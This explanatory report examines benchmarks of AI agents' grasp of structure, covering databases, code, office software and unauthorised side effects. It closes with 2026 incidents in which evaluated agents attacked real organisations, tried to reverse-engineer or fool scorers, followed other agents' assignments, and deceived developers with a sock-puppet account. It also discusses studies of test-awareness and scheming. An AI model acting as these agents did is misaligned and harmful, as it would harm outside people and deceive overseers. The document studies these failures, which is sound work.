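In many environments, the effect of an action also depends on what someone else knows. Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, a benchmark presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, test this with teams of agents in a simulated household. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms, knows facts that the others don't, and can send only a few messages. The benchmark uses an operator $K$, where $K_a(\varphi)$ means that agent $a$ knows the fact $\varphi$. If $\varphi$ is "the bowl is on the table", then

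$$K_a(K_b(\varphi))$$

means that $a$ knows that $b$ knows where the bowl is. The tasks go up to three levels of this.

In one task, a picture frame had to go on cabinet 43 in the kitchen. Only the first agent knew this, and it was barred from the kitchen. Each agent could send only one message. The first agent spent 15 turns on other jobs. Meanwhile, the second agent guessed cabinet 40 and told the third to put the frame there, which it did. By the time the first agent sent the right number, it was too late to move the frame. The first agent did not consider what its teammates would do without that information.

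The researchers also checked that agents could complete each task when every agent had all the information, so most failures should come from handling information, not from difficulty interacting with the furniture. They examined 40 failures by hand and attributed 37 to problems coordinating information.

The paper's main result is a contrast between acting and reporting. On the hard tasks, none of the seven models solved any task in all three attempts, yet they correctly answered 45 percent of questions about their teammates' beliefs. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first requires three successes in a row and the second is an average over single attempts. The comparison changes when both figures are averages and the standard tasks are included.

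| Average over seven models | Tasks solved | Belief questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tasks | 18.7% | 19.1% |
| Hard tasks | 5.2% | 45.0% |

On the standard tasks there is no gap on average between acting and reporting, and Gemini-Flash did better at acting (42.5 percent) than at reporting (27.5 percent). Three of the models had incomplete runs, which count as failures, but leaving them out doesn't change the pattern.

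The gap on the hard tasks partly reflects how the researchers made them. An automated task writer worked from examples, and current models had failed to carry out 90 percent of the examples for the hard set, compared with 80 percent for the standard set. Models would naturally fail to carry out more of the tasks based on the hard set's examples. This doesn't explain why the belief questions became so much easier, so the questions probably differ between the two sets. Each set also has only 40 tasks.

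Timing may also contribute. The agents answered the belief questions at the end, after reading every message. An agent may know by then that its teammate was missing a fact, but it may not have known this ten turns earlier, when it could still have helped.

The individual failures are harder to dismiss. In a task with four agents, one knew which table a glass belonged on but could message only one teammate. It tried to message a different one, and the system replied with the name of the agent it could reach. The first agent then messaged that teammate about a chest of drawers, never mentioned the table, and tried the blocked teammate again. Juneja and colleagues conclude that it hadn't updated its understanding of who could message whom. A company would face the same problem if one agent had read its data retention policy but failed to pass it on to another that was about to delete data.

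## Agents working on databases, code and software

Companies mostly use agents on databases, code and office software, which are the kinds of system that people depend on. Much of the structure in these systems is explicit, so a tester can often compute what an action will do, as the generator of a text game can.

### From a question to a query

Suppose a manager asks, "Which inactive customers have invoices that we still have to keep?" A text-to-SQL system, which turns questions into database queries, has to find the relevant tables and columns, work out how the tables connect, and write the conditions in SQL. If "inactive" means no login since 1 October 2024 and today is 7 October 2026, this query answers the question:

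```
SELECT DISTINCT c.customer_id, c.name
FROM customers c
JOIN invoices i ON i.customer_id = c.customer_id
WHERE c.last_login < '2024-10-01'
  AND i.issued > '2019-10-07';
```

The `JOIN` line pairs each invoice with its customer. A model could write the same line by following the foreign key or by noticing that both tables have a column called `customer_id`. Matching column names stops working if the linking column has a name like `ref2`, or if `customer_id` in one table refers to another company's customers.

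Many databases have few helpful names. In *Finding the Right Tables and Columns* (2026), 71 percent of the columns needed for the benchmark's questions had abbreviations or codes for names, such as `mtbfh`. Search models were worse at finding columns whose names were less like words. In an example from *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026), a system that had to count carcinogenic compounds wrote a wrong query when the relevant column was called `label`, but a correct one when it was called `carcinogenic_flag`.

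That failure is weak evidence about the system's grasp of structure, since nobody could tell from the word `label` what a plus or minus sign in the column means. Obscure names remove information as well as shortcuts. But the schema still specifies which tables a foreign key connects, whatever the names are. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) reports that models often invent joins or leave out necessary ones when the prompt doesn't include the relationships between tables. It recommends a semantic layer, in which people list the permitted joins and define terms such as "active users". This should make the queries more reliable, but a correct join then shows less about what the model can work out for itself.

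Testers usually score a query by execution accuracy, which means running it and comparing its result with that of a reference query. A wrong query can pass this test if it happens to return the same result. For example, suppose the task is to find inactive customers with recent invoices, and the database contains none. A query that joins the wrong tables might also return nothing and count as correct.

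### Changing the schema and keeping the question

In *EvoSchema*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2026) kept the questions in a text-to-SQL benchmark fixed but renamed, added, removed, split and merged tables and columns in the underlying schemas, and revised the reference queries to match. They tested several small open models and two versions of GPT. One of the small models, Code Llama, was tested both with ordinary training on text-to-SQL examples and with extra training on altered schemas. GPT-4 had no special training for the task.

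| Change to the schema | Code Llama, ordinary training | Code Llama, extra training | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 57% | 47% |
| Columns renamed | 54% | 52% | 45% |
| Tables renamed | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Irrelevant tables added | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| Tables split | 38% | 46% | 47% |
| Tables merged | 43% | 45% | 45% |

The drop from 58 to 40 percent when irrelevant tables appeared is the most informative result, because the correct queries had not changed. Zhang and colleagues found that Code Llama tended to join every table in the prompt. In its ordinary training, prompts had included only the tables each question needed, so joining all of them had usually worked. This model had the higher score on the original schemas, but it was using a rule that did not depend on the question.

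GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed, although it started lower. Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers could test only 569 questions on merged tables, compared with 1,068 on the original schemas. Since execution accuracy can be misleading, they also had people grade a sample of 200 queries for most kinds of change. In this grading, GPT-4 fell from 62 percent on the original schemas to 57 percent on split tables, and Code Llama with ordinary training fell from 65 to 48 percent. All these models are old, so the results are better evidence of what a shortcut looks like than of how current agents would score.

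The renaming also left names that a model could match by meaning, since "Customers" might become "Clients". *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes a harder test, in which a second model reworded the questions and renamed every table and column in eight databases so that old and new names shared no word of three or more letters. The agent answered 70 of 92 questions correctly in one half of the test and 59 of 85 in the other, or 73 percent overall. A faster model had passed these questions on to the agent, so the figure isn't comparable with scores on a whole benchmark.

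When models in that study were asked to complete half a benchmark question, they came closer to the original wording if they were told which dataset it came from, which suggests that they had seen the dataset before. But the tables had been renamed, so a memorized query would have used the wrong names. The agent must therefore have answered most of the 73 percent it got right without reciting queries, though it may still have relied on the new names.

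Reordering a table changes even less than renaming it, because column order usually doesn't affect the correct answer. But *MMTU* (2025) found that shuffling a table's rows lowered models' scores, and shuffling its columns lowered them more. *The Power of Order* (2026) describes a method that searches for the most damaging order, which lowered performance across several families of models. Some of this may come from difficulty reading the table, since two chat models in *MMTU* did better when the format put each value next to its column's name. *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions* (2026) found the leading commercial models much more robust than others, although even they had trouble when distortions misaligned rows and columns.

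Zhang and colleagues also removed columns and tables that questions needed, and trained a version of Code Llama to say when the schema was insufficient. The model did so in about 84 percent of these cases and wrote a query anyway in the rest. It also refused nearly 8 percent of the questions it had enough information to answer.

### The customer database under other names

The same approach can test whether an agent understands what a deletion does. Suppose 40 inactive customers have 310 orders and 120 invoices between them, and both foreign keys cascade. The tester first replaces the names with meaningless ones but keeps every relation.

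```
CREATE TABLE t1 (a integer PRIMARY KEY, b text, c date);
CREATE TABLE t2 (d integer PRIMARY KEY,
                 e integer REFERENCES t1 ON DELETE CASCADE);
CREATE TABLE t3 (f integer PRIMARY KEY,
                 g integer REFERENCES t1 ON DELETE CASCADE,
                 h date);
```

The agent can read the data but not change it. It must predict what `DELETE FROM t1 WHERE c < '2024-10-01'` would do to each table. The correct answer is that `t1` would lose 40 rows, `t2` 310 and `t3` 120.

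In the second version, the tester restores the original names and changes only the foreign key from `invoices` to `customers`, replacing CASCADE with SET NULL. The deletion would still remove 40 customers and 310 orders, but PostgreSQL would now keep the 120 invoices and empty their `customer_id` column. The company's accountants could then no longer use that column to tell which customer each invoice belonged to. An agent that reported only that the invoices were safe would have missed this consequence.

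| Meaningless names | One key changed | What the pair of results suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The agent's predictions follow the keys in schemas of this kind. |
| Right | Wrong | The agent may predict a cascade whenever tables are linked, without reading the rule. |
| Wrong | Right | The agent reads the rule but needs familiar names to follow the links. |
| Wrong | Wrong | The agent probably relies on names and on what usually happens. |

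The third row could also have a simpler explanation. An agent might lose track of eight single-letter columns, just as a person would. The tester can check this by replacing the letters with ordinary words that don't fit, such as `newsletter_clicks` for the invoices, because words are easier to keep apart.

Meaningless names also hide that `t3` contains invoices, so it would be unfair to expect the agent to connect the deletion with the retention rule. To test whether the agent makes that connection as well, the tester would have to rewrite the rule as "keep every row of `t3` for seven years after the date in `h`".

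*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) changes the database partway through the agent's work. The agent starts without a schema and answers 20 questions about a database of product reviews, learning as it goes which tables exist and, for example, which prices are in cents. A migration then alters the tables and some of the values, and the agent answers 20 more questions. If it relies on its old notes, it will write queries that don't fit the new database. This tests whether the agent notices that its knowledge is out of date, which a new schema at the start of a task would not test.

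### Rules that the schema doesn't show

Business software often adds rules that foreign keys don't express. *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents 234 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform companies use to manage equipment, staff requests and expenses. The paper's version of the platform has more than 4,000 business rules and 55 workflows, which are procedures that run automatically when certain data changes.

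In one example, an agent has to assign two pieces of equipment to an employee whose security clearance is just high enough for both. The first assignment gives the employee more than three items, which triggers a workflow that lowers the employee's clearance by one level. That change triggers another workflow, which removes any equipment the employee is no longer cleared for. The agent sees only confirmations that its assignments succeeded.

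Gupta and colleagues ran tasks in which the agent received either the tool's reply alone or the reply plus an audit log of every changed value in the database, including changes that the workflows made. The log raised the success rate by as much as seven times.

They call the agents' failure to predict such effects "dynamics blindness". The agents improved greatly when given the log, which suggests that much of the problem was missing information, since no agent could deduce a company's private clearance rule from a success message. Even with the log, the agents never saw the workflows' definitions and had to infer them from their effects. A test of understanding should give the agent the definitions and ask what the assignment will trigger. Tests that supply a tool's source code, like those by Liu, Hui and colleagues, come closer to this.

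An agent can also have the right information and still write a wrong query. *TRUST-SQL* (2026) describes a pilot in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, had to discover an unknown schema. When the model had to commit to a schema it had checked before writing SQL, it invented fewer tables and columns, but errors in the logic of otherwise well-chosen queries rose from 268 to 330. Some queries that had previously failed because of schema errors now failed because of logic errors.

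### What a passing test suite shows about code

Agents have completed software projects so large that small tests of understanding seem to have little practical relevance. In July 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a toolkit for running JavaScript programs, reported a port of Bun that covered 535,496 lines in 11 days with one engineer supervising. The figures are his own. One person could not closely read nearly 49,000 lines a day, so confidence in a port like this has to come largely from automated checks.

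A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks what it does. If the agent can't alter the tests, passing them shows that the new code behaves as required in those cases. When the code is a port, this is strong evidence that it is correct, because the tests describe what an independent, working program did. It is also evidence of some skill, since code is very unlikely to pass thousands of varied tests by luck.

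The suite provides less evidence about cases that nobody thought to test. Suppose a function decides whether the company must keep an invoice, and its tests use invoices that are one and ten years old. A version that wrongly applies a six-year limit will pass both tests. Engineers can look for such gaps by deliberately adding faults to the code and checking whether any test fails, but they can't do this for every possible fault.

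Passing the tests also doesn't show how the agent arrived at the code. In a port, the old program is a complete worked example, so an agent can translate one file at a time, run the tests and fix what breaks, with little idea of why the program has the parts it has. That may be enough for the project, but an engineer who later asks for a change across six files will depend on the agent understanding how those parts work together, which the port didn't test.

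The suite would be more informative if, before running it, the tester asked the agent which tests would fail after a change to the date format that a particular function returns. Running the suite with that change would then show whether the agent was right. An agent that has only learned to repair failures after seeing them would have no advantage on this question.

### An agent's map of a codebase

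Sapunov argues in *Do Code Agents Actually Understand the Code They're Working With?* that existing code benchmarks check an agent's output but not its developing picture of the program. *Theory of Code Space* (Sapunov, 2026) tests that picture directly on generated codebases, each with 27 to 30 modules, 70 to 84 connections between them, and neutral file names. About two thirds of the connections are import statements, which name the other module explicitly. The rest are harder to see, as when a configuration file determines which modules the program loads at startup.

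The agent has 20 actions, such as opening a file or searching for a word. After every three, it has to write down all the connections it believes exist. Sapunov combines the list's precision $P$ (how many of the listed connections are real) and recall $R$ (how many of the real ones are listed) in a single score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.676 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.664, while the other four models scored between 0.147 and 0.470. A simple program that read the configuration and followed import statements scored 0.577. The two best models did only a little better overall, but they found kinds of connection that the program could not detect. For example, GPT-5.3-Codex found 5 of the 16 connections in which one module's output feeds another.

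These scores depend on both what an agent knows and how well it follows the answer format. The codebases also contained rules, such as "this module must not import that one", and every model scored zero on them with Sapunov's first instructions. After he defined the fields and added examples, Claude scored 0.778, although the models hadn't become better at reading code. Similarly, 45 percent of the false connections that Gemini 2.5 Flash listed came from confusing importing a module with calling it, which the instructions had not clearly distinguished.

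The maps also changed in ways that a final score would not show. Gemini 2.5 Pro left out 12 correct connections that it had included in its previous report, although the code had not changed. Sapunov suggests that the model may have summarised the code from scratch each time instead of updating its list. If so, the missing connections might still have influenced its edits. To find out, a tester would have to ask the model for a change that depended on one of them.

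Scores also depended on how the models received the files. GPT-5.3-Codex did worse when given all the files at once (0.457) than when it explored them, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did better (0.696 compared with 0.469). Without its own earlier maps, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.538. Sapunov ran each model once on each of three codebases, all of the same design, so the results are preliminary, and the difference between the top two models is too small to be meaningful.

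Tracking which files an agent visits does not replace asking it about the code's structure. *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026) found that the files and functions agents visited in succession were no closer together in the dependency graph, the network of links between parts of a program, than chance would predict. The places they visited did form a connected region of the graph, but the agents' own recent steps predicted their next moves better than the graph did. The analysis covers only the 46 percent of visited items that could be placed on the graph, but it suggests that an agent can work in the right area without following the links.

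Sometimes an agent's harness, rather than the model, maps the codebase. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) compared the source code of 13 coding agents. Some leave the model to search for what it needs, whereas Aider's harness builds a dependency graph and uses it to select code for the model to read.

### Long tasks on a desktop

Office work adds another difficulty, because the relevant structure is spread over several applications. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on complete professional workflows with specialised desktop software. Its 108 tasks take a person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026).

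The benchmark has two scores. Full completion counts a task only if the agent meets every requirement, while partial completion gives credit for the requirements it meets. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports that its largest model fully completed 21.2 percent of tasks and scored 53.3 percent with partial credit. The fully completed tasks account for 21.2 of those 53.3 points, so the model earned about 41 percent of the credit on average on the tasks it did not fully complete.

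The best rate of full completion at the benchmark's release in June 2026 was 20.6 percent. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, but that is a partial score, so the two numbers can't be compared to measure how much agents improved. The rate of full completion behind that score could be almost anything up to 72.6 percent. The difference can be crucial when judging whether an agent understands structure. An agent that deletes the inactive customers, writes the report and emails it to the manager may have met three of four requirements but failed the fourth, which was to keep the invoices.

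*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) notes that the failures on OSWorld 2.0 include losing track of constraints and missing hidden state. These are failures to grasp or remember structure, but the overall score combines them with misplaced clicks and unfinished work. Differences between harnesses also make scores harder to compare, since *LongHorizon-Harness* lets its agent run shell commands, while most of the main baselines only operate the screen.

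### Side effects and permission

A test that checks only whether the requested result exists can give a perfect score to an agent that also caused damage. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) describes a run in which an agent created two problem records instead of the one requested. The checker found a matching record and counted the run as a success. An audit of the runs found that unrequested changes were rare, but a stray change in these tasks could not trigger others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the entire final database with the correct one, so duplicates and changes to unrelated records count as errors.

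*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures unauthorised changes directly. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets, and each comes with a list of the changes the user has authorised. For example, an agent asked to reply to a customer about an outage is not authorised to comment on the company's internal ticket. Eleven models each attempted every task once. They made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2 percent of all runs, and in 12.8 percent of the runs that met the user's goal.

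The second figure includes 45 tasks in which the request was ambiguous and the agent was supposed to ask a question before changing anything. These tasks had no goal to check, so every run counted as successful. On the remaining tasks, only 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

Unauthorised changes were about twice as common where records depended on each other or related records were in different tools. This might suggest that agents have trouble with linked structures. Readers can use the published rates to separate the ambiguous tasks from the others.

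| Structure | All tasks | Ambiguous tasks | Other tasks (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largely isolated records | 9.4% | 10.6% | 9% |
| Outside recipients | 11.0% | 16.7% | 9% |
| Dependent records, such as a recurring meeting | 22.1% | 76.1% | 9% |
| Related records in different tools | 21.0% | 62.2% | 7% |

Linked records made a difference only when the request was ambiguous. Agents then usually asked a question if the records were isolated but guessed if they were linked, perhaps because the links made one candidate look like the obvious choice. However, only eight ambiguous tasks had linked records, so the 76.1 percent may reflect the peculiarities of a few examples.

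*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tests whether agents do things that the user needs but hasn't asked for, which is nearly the opposite ability. In one of its 205 scenarios, a user wants to share a colleague's wireless earphones so that each can listen to a podcast with one earbud. Besides connecting the earphones, the agent has to combine the left and right channels, centre the balance and restart playback, which pauses when the channel setting changes. It can discover all of this by reading the phone's settings and the replies to its actions.

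The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of scenarios and met 72.7 percent of the requirements on average. In scenarios with a risk of irreversible harm, such as deleting files that have no backup, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest pass rate, 50 percent. These rates don't estimate how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, and had an automated writer make scenarios harder until a model failed. The agents also couldn't ask the user anything. The analysis of 156 partial failures is more informative. In these cases the agent could have found the facts it needed, and one of three common patterns was acting without first exploring the environment.

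The two benchmarks would score some actions differently. The user never mentioned combining the audio channels, so a strict list of authorised changes would forbid it unless the designers had thought to include it. An agent that did exactly what people asked and nothing more would do well on *Task Success Is Not Enough* and badly on *Implicit Intelligence*. An agent can work out from the structure that the earphones need a combined channel and that the internal ticket concerns the same outage, but not which of these it may act on. Some failures on either benchmark may therefore come from poor judgement about permission rather than a failure to understand the links.

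Testers also need reliable evidence of what an agent has changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of incidents and exploits involving agents and files, and concluded that neither users nor agents reliably recognise what a command has done to the file system. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026), the scoring program compares the database before and after each trial instead of relying on the agent's account. The researchers first damaged the data themselves to check that the program would detect it. They score the accuracy of the agent's report separately, which distinguishes an agent that admits the damage it caused from one that causes the same damage and reports success.

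### Which tests isolate a grasp of structure

The paired deletions on the customer database best isolate an agent's understanding of structure, because the agent has to predict each result from the schema, and a schema that looks familiar can require a different answer. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with irrelevant tables can also show that a model is relying on a shortcut, but a model may correctly ignore extra tables without knowing what a foreign key does.

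Sapunov's maps measure an agent's picture of the code more directly than any test suite, but the results depend heavily on how he asks for the map. The side-effect benchmarks are better at finding harmful behaviour than at explaining it. For example, an agent that updates a linked ticket may not have understood the link, or may have understood it and thought the update helpful. Asking the agent beforehand what else the change would affect could distinguish these cases, although the question might make the agent more careful.

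OSWorld 2.0 and the Bun port measure results. They show much better than a quiz whether agents can finish long and valuable work, so someone deciding whether to use an agent for similar work would reasonably give them more weight. They are less useful for predicting how an agent will handle an unfamiliar schema or a rule that nobody has tested, because an agent can get the same result by understanding the structure or by correcting its mistakes until the checks pass. Correcting mistakes works only where the checks catch them and the agent can undo them.

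## What incidents in 2026 show about agents' grasp of where they were

Between April and July 2026, agents taking cybersecurity tests at three organisations acted against people and companies outside the tests. Such a test has a boundary, which separates the machines an agent may attack from everything else, and a scorer, the program that determines whether the agent succeeded. Both are part of the structure the agent acts on, just as the retention rule is part of the structure of the customer database. The reports on these incidents describe what the agents wrote before they acted, which gives some idea of what they took their situation to be.

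### Told that nothing was real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six test runs in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must break into a machine and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look. But the machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that helped run the tests.

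According to Anthropic, the models therefore mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. This mistake was reasonable at first, because designers of such tests often make simulated targets look real. The models differed in how they interpreted later evidence.

Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three models, came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In all four runs of this test, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the company was real, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic later says the model carried on because of this assumption whenever it recognised a real system. That goes further than Anthropic's own description of the four runs, which doesn't report what the model thought it was allowed to do in the other two.

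Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public registry, and 15 real systems ran it. Early in the run, it had reasoned that on the real internet this would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated. It didn't recognise the authorities that vouched for the security of its connections, and it took the systems' 2026 date as proof that they were staged. The authorities and the date were genuine. Mythos 5 never reconsidered, and when automated scanners began installing the software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

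The third model, which Anthropic uses only for internal research, also assumed for most of its run that its targets were simulated. Then it noticed that a machine it had entered belonged to an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the machine was real, and stopped.

Anthropic notes that only the newest model stopped, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison. The models also had different clues. An account belonging to an unrelated owner is harder to explain away than a realistic website, so the newest model may have had better evidence.

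Mythos 5's belief survived a lot of contrary evidence, and the prompt may be partly responsible. Suppose a company tells an agent that it is working on a disposable copy of the customer database, when it is in fact connected to the live one. If the clues $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ are independent of each other under both hypotheses, the agent should update its odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{live} \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)}{P(\text{copy} \mid e_1, \ldots, e_n)} = \frac{P(\text{live})}{P(\text{copy})} \times \prod_{i=1}^{n} \frac{P(e_i \mid \text{live})}{P(e_i \mid \text{copy})}$$

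An agent that trusts the prompt might start with odds of 1 to 99 that the database is live. If a clue, such as a new order arriving during the task, is three times as likely on a live database, it raises the odds only to 1 to 33. Five such clues raise them to 243 to 99, a probability of 71 percent. But an agent that explains away each clue as it arrives, as Mythos 5 did with the scanners, will still put the odds at 1 to 99 after the fifth.

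The agent also doesn't need to be convinced that the invoices are real to be careful with them. Odds of 1 to 33 mean a 3 percent chance that they are, which is reason enough to ask before deleting them. Anthropic likewise says that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were not ideal behaviour, whatever it believed. How much risk an agent accepts depends on its objective as well as its beliefs.

### A boundary the agents knew about

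In July, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a test program using one specified flaw. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examines what followed. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

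These agents did not mistake Hugging Face for part of the test. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it. The investigators found no agent that concluded the attack was an intended part of its task, although they checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. The reasoning they read counts strongly against Fortune's (2026) earlier suggestion, in July, that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

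The agents were wrong about the scorer, however. Within hours of making contact, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any of their tasks, and OpenAI's scorer would have accepted it. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used anything other than the specified flaw. From this and the research paper on ExploitGym, they concluded that the scorer would check their transcripts. An agent that had already seen its flag called itself "poisoned" because it expected the scorer to find the flag in its transcript and disqualify it. The agents spent days looking for ways to fool a check that OpenAI had not implemented.

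Wijk and colleagues judge that the attack on Hugging Face "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" rather than by stealing answers. They had AI agents classify the reasons given by 100 of the attackers who joined during the busiest hour, and an attacker could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
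| Finding solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carrying out another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping the other agents | 21 |

The main motive for about 60 of them was to learn about the scorer, and for about 30 it was to find solutions or records. The investigators didn't have time to check the classifications closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

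If that judgement is right, the agents had a detailed model of their situation. They knew that they were taking a test, what counted as a flag and which machines were off limits. They also had a theory of how the scorer worked, but it included a check that didn't exist, and much of what they did followed from that one false assumption. An agent makes a similar mistake when it relies on last year's documentation after someone has changed the schema. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't see how the scorer treated that answer. Some agents arranged for information about the scorer to reach the others after their own runs had ended. One of these attempts revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but the agents never discovered that the check didn't exist.

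The agents revised some other beliefs more successfully. When their machines began to reset without warning, several agents suspected a memory shortage. They dropped this idea after others reported resets with little memory in use, and one agent set up automatic monitoring to distinguish between the remaining explanations. Others used very little data to predict the time of the next reset with great confidence, and were wrong.

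Wijk and colleagues found that many of the attacking agents had only a broad hope of finding something useful. One leading agent hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be involved in hosting the ExploitGym programs, but the investigators couldn't determine whether it had good reason to think so.

The agents' view of who could give permission is harder to interpret. They may have treated assignments from other agents as instructions because, according to one researcher, their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset and asked the other agents for consent. Another refused, saying this would be manipulating a real person, and the first complied. Neither consulted a human. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, and none in which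 an agent tried to do so.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions in the attack as misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks, not as the result of a misunderstanding. OpenAI says in its technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe, but METR's investigation did not cover that claim.

### Limits that nobody stated

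The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of these runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

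By these figures, Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of its 35. The percentage is a poor guide to how often Mythos 5 would do this again. Most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort, and the Mythos 5 runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone or to use the internet only for downloading tools. AISI says it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. Unlike the OpenAI agents, these agents didn't break an explicit rule, so the incident shows little about whether they would have recognised one. They did fail to act on an implicit limit, since a software developer who has never heard of the exercise can't have agreed to take part in it. In some runs, an error in the prompt led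 the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the intended scope. But agents took unsanctioned actions even in runs where they had all the instructions they needed for the task.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 searched the internet for keywords from its task, found an unrelated software project and tried to get malicious code accepted into it. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model wrote, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". (GitHub is a site where developers share code.) Even so, it appears to have concluded that the project and its developers were part of the exercise.

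In Anthropic's test, the same model, Mythos 5, had taken the date as proof that its surroundings were staged. It drew opposite conclusions from the date in the two runs and carried on both times. Two runs are too few to establish a pattern, but they suggest that believing the internet is real isn't enough to stop the model if it still thinks the people it meets are part of the exercise.

The agent also tried to conceal what it was doing. When a user warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it, then used a second account to support the denial and timed the message to look independent. This suggests that the agent was tracking what its readers knew and would believe. It doesn't show that the agent believed they were real people, since deceiving simulated developers would have required the same tactics.

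### Recognising a test

None of these incidents shows what the same agent would have done in the same situation if it had believed it was somewhere else. Controlled studies come closer. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model's rate of mentioning that it was being tested rose from 2 percent to 20.6 percent over one OpenAI training run. The study also found causal evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they think they are being tested than when they don't.

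The rise could mean that the model had become better at recognising tests, more suspicious in general or more willing to mention a suspicion. To tell the first from the second, researchers also need to know how often the model calls a real task a test. If it did so in 20 percent of real tasks too, the remark would be almost no evidence of a test. Mythos 5 made this kind of mistake in Anthropic's test, and a study that uses only tests cannot measure how common such mistakes are.

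In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (October 2025), Hua, Qin and colleagues trained a model to write code in a slightly different style when it was being tested. They then altered its internal activations to suppress its recognition of the test. The model went back to the style it used in ordinary work, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The result shows that such an intervention can work, but it doesn't show how other models represent their situation, because the researchers had trained this behaviour into the model themselves.

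The same question could be tested safely on the customer database. A tester would tell an agent in a sealed environment that the database is a disposable copy, and prepare three versions of it:

- a plain copy;
- a copy with more realistic names and addresses, which should make no difference;
- a copy with planted evidence that it is live, such as new orders arriving and a note from a colleague who is using it.

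An agent that understood its situation would delete rows freely in the first two and stop to ask in the third. This would also give every model the same clue at the same point, which didn't happen in Anthropic's incidents.

### What an agent writes and what moves it

Most of the evidence about belief in these reports comes from the agents' written reasoning, and a transcript alone can't show whether the agents based their actions on that reasoning, in Chacón Sartori's sense. Opus 4.7 may have continued because it thought the real company must be part of the exercise, or it may have produced that reason to justify what it would have done anyway. Anthropic's word for this is "rationalized", which suggests the second explanation, but Anthropic doesn't report an experiment that could decide between them.

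Agents' actions can be better evidence of what they believe than their statements. The OpenAI agents already had flags that would have passed, yet they went on working for days, and some gave up their remaining chance of success to gather information about the scorer. This would make little sense unless they expected a further check, so the evidence that they believed in one goes beyond their word. Anthropic's newest model changed what it was doing once it had concluded that its target was real, which gives similar support for thinking it believed that conclusion.

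An agent that expected someone to read its reasoning might write it for effect. This is less likely for the OpenAI agents, which seem to have assumed that the scorer would look at their actions but not their reasoning, although Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents assumed this. The record of their actions was less reliable, because about 7 percent of the transcripts contained tool results that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small trials.

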